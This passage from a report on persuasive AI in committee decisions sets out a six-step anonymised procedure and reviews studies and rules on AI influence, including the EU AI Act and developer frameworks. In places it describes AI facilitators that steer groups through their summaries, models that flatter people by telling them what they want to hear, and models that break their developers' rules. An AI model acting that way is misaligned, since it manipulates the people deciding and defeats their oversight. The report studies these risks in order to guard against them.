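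1. **Anonymous submission.** Authors send their proposals to a clerk, who removes the names and marks any plan whose author would earn money from it.
2. **Restatement.** A restater puts each plan into the same one-page form, and the author checks it.
3. **Private first scores.** Members read the five forms and privately score each plan from 0 to 100.
4. **Critique.** Two critics read the original proposals and write up to 300 words against each plan.
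5. **Capped discussion.** Members speak for up to five minutes each. Authors answer questions in writing through the clerk, in at most 400 words per plan.
6. **Second private vote.** Members score the plans again, and the highest average wins. The clerk then publishes the names, the originals and both sets of scores.

The first scores come third because members who had already read 90 pages of good prose would build its effect into their scores.

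| Step | Advantage it removes | Advantage that remains | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous submission | The firm's reputation | Polish and length | An author who submits several plans through friends |
| Restatement | Polish and length | Confident forecasts and well-chosen facts | The restater, by choosing which facts fit on the page |
| First scores | Speaking first | Errors that members share, such as advice from the same chatbot | A clerk who leaks early scores |
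| Critique | Being the only expert on the barrier | Flaws that outsiders can't see | A critic who goes easy on one plan |
| Capped discussion | The model's speed and volume | Picking the best 400 words from hundreds of drafts | Members who repeat the firm's case in their own time |
| Second vote | Pressure to agree aloud | Any view that a misleading argument has already changed | Members who give their favourite's rivals a zero |

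The barrier leads on the first scores, with an average of 71 to the meadow's 63. Its entry for running costs on the form is "not stated". A critic writes that a similar barrier costs another city £900,000 a year. The model replies that newer designs cost a third of that. Several members believe the critic, and the meadow wins the second vote by 68 to 59.

This looks like a success, but the scores would have moved in the same way if the critic had been persuasive and wrong.

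### Where the safeguards conflict

Anonymity can hide expertise that members need to judge a claim. For example, they might not know that the person who proposed the meadow has spent 20 years measuring the river.

The loss is probably smaller for forecasts. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people estimate 14 future quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and turtle strandings. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be most accurate. Their procedure, which is related to Delphi, is the closest tested equivalent of the flood committee's. People make private estimates, discuss them, and privately estimate again, then an organiser averages the results. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* advises hiding names on the first estimates to limit the influence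 of seniority, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends similar steps for judging research papers.

Anonymity also hides interests. The clerk's mark partly solves this, but if only one local firm builds barriers, everyone can work out from the mark who wrote the plan. The committee should probably accept that, since a hidden interest in a £40 million contract is worse than a recognisable author.

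Restatement can weaken a critique in two ways. A critic who reads only the one-page form can't find what the clerk left out, so these critics read the originals. The clerk may also blunt the critique by restating it, turning "this barrier will push the flood into Eastside" into "water levels downstream may change". Leaving the critique as written avoids this, but then the most vivid prose that members read comes from someone whose job is to be one-sided. A compromise would be to restate all of the critique except one objection, which the critic may put in their own words.

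Each step gives the clerk more control. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI debaters used a similar procedure to draft a constitution. They wrote proposals separately, reacted to an anonymous pool of them, made final arguments and voted on each point. A single agent, the Secretary, pooled the proposals, summarised where the debaters agreed, wrote the constitution and counted the votes. Although the debaters could vote against anything in the text, they couldn't vote for a point the Secretary had left out.

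Small biases add up when one person or model runs every step. Suppose the clerk's choices at four steps each make the barrier look a quarter of a standard deviation better. Together they add one standard deviation, the same bonus that raised an author's share of wins from 20% to 49% in the toy model. If four people with unrelated biases of that size ran the steps, the biases would partly cancel. Their typical total would be half as large, and it would favour different plans on different occasions.

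*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes further checks, which remain untested. The system would delete one contribution, rewrite the summary and see what changed, to find out whose contribution shaped a sentence. Participants could challenge at least three passages per round, and people would have to approve the final text. The AI facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) follows a readable rulebook and cites the rules behind each decision, partly because such agents could steer groups. The flood committee could have someone read a similar log to check whether the clerk treated all five plans alike.

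### Different models, shared mistakes

A cheap way to divide the clerk's job is to give each step to a different AI model. This provides less independence than it seems to, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *k* judges are worth

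*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. By a similar calculation, ten people were worth between four and six independent judges.

The answers counted as correct were those that most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared mistakes may be defensible readings. But on another test, which had fixed answers, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped either, since errors correlated at 0.39 across companies and about 0.44 within them.

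*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, with ten judges worth 3.5 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed, and at 0.24 on average between different models. Mixing models therefore seems to help a little, but a committee shouldn't count approval from three models as three independent opinions.

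Mixing models helps more when they act as critics, because only one of them has to find a flaw. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all 11 together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The barrier's missing running cost is also an omission, and the form exposed it only because somebody had thought to include a line for it. The form has no line for what happens to Eastside, so at least one critic should be a person who knows the river.

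Pooling several critics' comments also brings in more false alarms. The 11 systems made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Many were presumably duplicates, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. A committee that read that many comments would have little time left to consider the plans.

### How to test the procedure

A city can't learn much about its procedure from one decision, but it can rehearse with volunteers and old proposals. To see whether the procedure reduces the effect of polish, the city could run the fixed-substance test on panels that use the procedure and panels that don't. If the procedure works, the panels that use it should show a smaller gap between their judgments of the plain and polished versions of a plan.

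The difficult part is keeping the substance fixed while changing the style. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 504 machine-learning papers to sound more or less confident, then used software to check that the rewrites kept the meaning, technical terms and facts. AI reviewers consistently favoured the more confident versions.

However, the less confident versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The reviewers may have been penalising unusually timid papers more than rewarding confident ones. The less confident versions also did worst on the factual check, partly because of the hedges. A city that runs such a test should include the original wording to distinguish these two effects.

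The test would also need many judges. In the experiment by Feld and colleagues, professional editing raised economists' ratings by 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, a city would need about 390 independent scores of each version. To show that its procedure halves the effect, it would need about 3,100 scores of each version with the procedure and another 3,100 of each without it. Several cities could share the work, or they could test a cruder kind of polish that has a larger effect.

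Planted flaws are a better test of the critique. People miss many of them, too. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal added nine major errors to reports of medical trials, and 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the AI systems, and making the test harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A city should do both. It could, for example, delete the maintenance costs from one plan. It should also include plans with no planted flaw, to catch critics who attack everything.

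If members are estimating something measurable, comparing their first and final votes can also show whether discussion moved their estimates closer to the true value. In the reef study, 44 people changed at least one best estimate after the discussion, and 36 of them became more accurate. Six of the eight groups improved, but only slightly. Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, and in some Delphi experiments such groups improved just as much.

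Checking outcomes later is the most convincing test, but it works poorly for floods. If the city wants protection against a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year, there is only about a 10% chance that one will happen within ten years. The city will also never learn how the four rejected plans would have performed. Members could instead forecast things the city can soon measure, such as the project's cost after two years and the highest river level next winter.

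### Deliberative polls as a standard

Many group decisions have no right answer to check, even later, but a tester can still ask whether an AI changed people's minds in a good way. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polling as its standard, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the survey again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

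The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, on topics such as taxes, clean energy and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated some of the proposals before and after talking to one of six AI models. The models had no instructions to persuade, and the policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead of policy.

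Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so discussing the issue seems to have caused it. But the polls had brought the average views of Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, and the AI conversations didn't. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the models told people what they wanted to hear.

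Under this standard, a change of mind is good if a fair process produces it, so people can agree on the standard without agreeing on taxes. The standard depends on the process being fair, but Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing. Polls also go out of date, and an AI might differ from a poll because it gives people better information. For such reasons, the researchers don't propose their benchmark as a target for training models.

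The result is moderately reassuring about chatbots that act as discussion partners, but it is much weaker evidence about the barrier firm's model, which defends one side. A correlation across 65 proposals also can't show that the influence was fair on any one of them. A model could match the polls on 64 proposals and push people hard on the one its owner cares about.

A city could hold a deliberative poll of residents on the five plans. If the committee's scores moved in the opposite direction from the residents', that would be a good reason to reread the restatements and critiques for signs of steering, though it wouldn't prove that steering had occurred.

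### Will the losers accept the result?

Four of the five authors will lose, and the city needs them to accept the decision. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. In their experiment, 181 people voted on three proposals, such as raising the American minimum wage to $30 an hour. However they voted, they then saw a decision that went against them.

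About half of these participants had first explored a display that showed where others stood and played recordings of them talking about their lives. They trusted the decision more than the rest did, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. They also said they were more willing to abide by it, by 0.34, though that difference could be due to chance. Their views on the policies themselves didn't measurably change.

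Some participants had also done a 45-minute interview with an AI about their experiences. The interview made them feel more heard but didn't clearly raise their trust. The display increased trust less among them than among the other participants. The researchers suspect that people who had put more into the process were more bothered by losing. The residents who wrote about flood doors may feel the same way.

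Anonymity and restatement also remove two things participants valued, hearing real voices and knowing people's backgrounds. Several participants also wanted to know why a proposal had failed, and one objected that majority support isn't a reason. After the second vote, the flood committee could publish each author's first-hand account and the members' reasons for their scores.

However, the display increased trust in a result that the researchers had fixed. They chose which participants the display showed so that average support matched the outcome they wanted. A city could do the same, and the losers would have trouble noticing. Their acceptance therefore doesn't show that the procedure was fair, just as participants' satisfaction didn't show that AI facilitators hadn't steered them. The residents' group would have a better reason to accept defeat if it could recount the votes and compare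 every restatement with its original.

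## What laws, developers and public bodies require

The flood committee's six steps are voluntary, and existing rules address persuasive AI in other ways. The EU bans some manipulative techniques and requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. AI companies set limits for their own models. Governments and research funders also have procedural rules, most of which predate language models.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

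Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. The ban applies to a system only if it meets all four conditions set out in the European Commission's guidelines.

1. **Practice.** Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban therefore covers both the company that supplies an AI and the organisation that uses it.
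2. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. **Distortion.** The techniques aim to distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. **Harm.** The decision causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

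There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

The ban expressly covers groups, so it can apply to a committee. The Commission includes systems that picked up manipulative techniques from their training data without anyone intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to require someone who means to manipulate. The ban can also apply when people know that an AI is trying to influence them but can't resist.

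The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, in which an AI draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. An AI facilitator whose summaries regularly left out one member's objections would come close to this, but it would break the law only if it also met the conditions on distortion and harm.

### An honest but overwhelming adviser

Suppose the flood committee belongs to a city in the EU. The barrier firm's model generates 37 true claims in favor of the barrier in 15 minutes, about the rate in Hackenburg's experiments. The committee, which had preferred the meadow, then votes for the barrier.

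The firm is using an AI system, so it meets the first condition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because the claims are true, relevant and made openly, and the Commission treats lawful persuasion as outside the ban. A lawyer for the residents could argue that making so many claims exploits a mental shortcut, because the case looks strong to people who can't check them. But Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't establish that this happens, and a court that reads the ban narrowly is unlikely to assume it.

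The third condition is only partly met, because the members made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, but true information normally makes a decision better informed. Whether the fourth is met depends on the barrier. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that significant harm includes financial and economic harm, and that its severity, scale and reversibility matter. A barrier that fails in a flood could therefore meet the condition, but one that is only the second-best plan probably wouldn't.

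A firm whose model makes false claims is at greater legal risk, because deception is one of the listed techniques. Causation would still be hard to prove. Models did not become more persuasive when researchers told them to make things up, so the firm could argue that the vote would have been the same without the false claims.

The Act puts stricter duties on AI systems meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them, but a committee's vote is neither an election nor a referendum. Those duties are part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in the AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

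### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is less demanding. The European Commission says providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. According to Covington, another law firm, the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that the person is interacting with AI. Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for most organisations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

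The city itself might be the provider. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines providers to include public authorities that have an AI system developed and put it into service under their own name, so a city that commissioned its own AI facilitator would be responsible for the notice.

The duty depends on direct interaction, so how much it tells a committee depends on the AI's position.

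| Position of the AI | Who should get a notice | Who may never find out |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser to one member | That member | Colleagues who hear the member repeat its arguments |
| Participant or facilitator | Everyone in the discussion | Nobody, if the notice works |
| Drafter | Whoever asks it for a draft | Members who get the text from a colleague or clerk |
| Judge | Whoever operates it | Authors whose proposals it scores |

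Article 50 also covers AI-written text published on matters of public interest, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* explains. But the Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for. An engineer at the barrier firm could therefore read the model's 90-page proposal, sign it and submit it without a label.

The honest but overwhelming adviser falls under Article 50 if members chat with it directly. It must then identify itself as an AI, but it may still make all 37 of its claims.

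### Whether a label reduces persuasion

The European Commission expects people to make informed decisions more easily when they know they are dealing with AI. Experiments give little reason to think that labelling AI makes it less persuasive.

In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI had written the message, others saw one saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted views by 9.7 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved or how accurate they thought the message was. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but it would probably have detected one that halved the shift.

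In other settings, labelling content as AI-generated can reduce trust in it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the US and UK in 2024. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The label therefore didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones.

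Labeling an AI participant could even make it more persuasive, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. That effect disappeared when they couldn't reply, which fits the Stanford result. But in the South Korean groups, some seniors ignored points because an AI had made them. These studies differ too much to predict which effect a committee should expect.

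Disclosure is still useful for other reasons. If five committee members learn that they all consulted the same chatbot, they can treat their agreement as closer to one opinion than five. But members would probably learn more from knowing who pays for an AI and which side it has been told to argue, and Article 50 doesn't require disclosure of either.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind track

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated each model's persuasiveness from low to critical. OpenAI removed persuasion from the updated version (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), arguing that persuasion needs society-wide solutions and that its risks didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025)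 that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Constantin, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026), reported another rewrite, prompted by a model's hacking abilities.

The risk has since returned as harmful manipulation in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework lists it beside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Unlike the other three risks, manipulation has no tiers describing increasingly dangerous abilities, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

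Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company introduced this threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and calls it exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

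Google DeepMind tests models against the threshold by measuring how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, US and India. Participants gave their opinion and then either talked to an AI, which in some cases had explicit instructions to manipulate them, or took part in a comparison without AI. Researchers then measured their opinions again and observed their choices in tasks such as a simulated investment. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. A model's score on investments may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on a hospital committee.

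These tests concern one person at a time, and OpenAI's category concerns campaigns aimed at the public, so neither covers a committee of nine. Both companies also look for manipulation. A model that wins with a large number of true claims would score low on a test of manipulative tactics, and a facilitator that steers a group by accident isn't part of any campaign.

### Rules for how models behave

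Companies also publish rules for their models' everyday conduct. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using its models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the October 2026 revision, which left these limits unchanged, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The new version warns that a model undermines a person's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions, and OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

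The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids influencing people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. It warns that an AI that nudges people could affect society far more than one person doing the same, because the AI talks to so many people. But it doesn't count a persuasive essay requested by a user as dishonest, even if the model disagrees with the essay, because it treats the essay as a performance.

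That exception is reasonable, since lawyers and debaters also write one-sided cases. It also shows why such rules do little for committees, because they mostly protect the user. When the barrier firm asks a model for the best case for its barrier, the firm is the user. The nine people who read the result are third parties, and a model that follows its user's intent will try to persuade them.

Models also don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used AI judges to check 16 models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules overall, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old. A persuader can also avoid a company's rules by using an openly available model.

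### Procedural rules in public bodies

Public bodies already require several of the safeguards, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

- **Anonymity.** NASA runs dual-anonymous grant programmes.
- **Standard formats.** The British Treasury's *Green Book* has long made departments present spending plans under the same five headings, covering strategy, economics, commercial terms, finance and management. It also requires an adjustment for optimism. For unusual civil engineering, which would probably include a movable barrier, the traditional starting point is to add up to 66% to the estimated construction cost.
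- **Critique.** A 2004 American law requires the Director of National Intelligence to make sure that agencies carry out "red-team analysis" of their conclusions where appropriate.
- **Caps.** The US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, limits the research plan in a standard grant application to 12 pages.

The Treasury's rule adjusts forecasts for optimism using the record of similar projects, so an author gains less from sounding sure. The other safeguards don't make this correction. Restatement, for example, leaves a confident forecast in place.

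The clearest response to the volume of text AI can produce also comes from the National Institutes of Health. In July 2025 the agency announced a limit of six applications a year for each lead researcher. One person had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI had made this possible. It also refuses to consider applications that AI has substantially developed. The cap is easy to enforce, but the ban relies on detecting AI text. In 2023 the agency had already forbidden reviewers to use generative AI for their critiques, mainly to keep applications confidential.

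Guidance for citizens' assemblies covers AI in less detail. The 2020 principles for public deliberation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, call for skilled facilitation, a wide range of evidence, a chance for participants to choose some of the speakers, and organisers who work at arm's length from the authority that commissioned the process. An AI facilitator could formally meet all these requirements and still steer the group through its summaries. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI addresses this problem more directly. It commits countries to protecting people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, but lets each country decide how.

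In 2025 the Scottish Government used a British AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 consultation responses about cosmetic procedures into themes, and officials checked the results. The British government's *AI Playbook* from the same year tells civil servants to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Officials would have to compare the themes with the original responses to detect steering, because a sensible-looking list of themes can still leave out an unusual objection.

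### Leaving procedure to institutions, or making it binding

The evidence isn't strong enough to choose one procedure for everyone. The right safeguards also depend on the decision. Hiding names, for example, can hide expertise that a committee needs, and six steps may be worthwhile for a £40 million flood plan but excessive for a staff rota. An institution can also comply with an unwelcome rule in form only, such as by appointing a critic who raises minor objections.

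Institutions may not protect themselves if the choice is left to them. They may have little reason to suspect a problem, because a persuasive author can gain a lot of control while decisions barely get worse. Restraint also puts an advocate at a disadvantage, because a firm that limits its own model to 400 words will probably lose to one that doesn't. And if one company's AI advises thousands of committees, a slight bias towards certain plans may be visible only to someone who can compare all the committees.

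Binding procedures can work for group decisions. EU law, for example, requires public authorities to publish their criteria before they judge bids for large contracts, which stops a buyer from changing the criteria to suit a bid it already likes. That rule addresses a well-understood abuse, but nobody yet knows which safeguard best controls persuasive AI.

A reasonable compromise would be to leave the procedure to each institution but require public bodies to keep records of important decisions. These would include the original proposals, members' first and final votes, and the instructions given to any AI that took part. Public bodies would publish the records afterwards where confidentiality allows. This would cost little and let researchers compare procedures across many committees. It would also make the existing law more useful. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the EU's ban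 on manipulation can complain to a national authority, but they would have little evidence without a record of what the AI told the committee.
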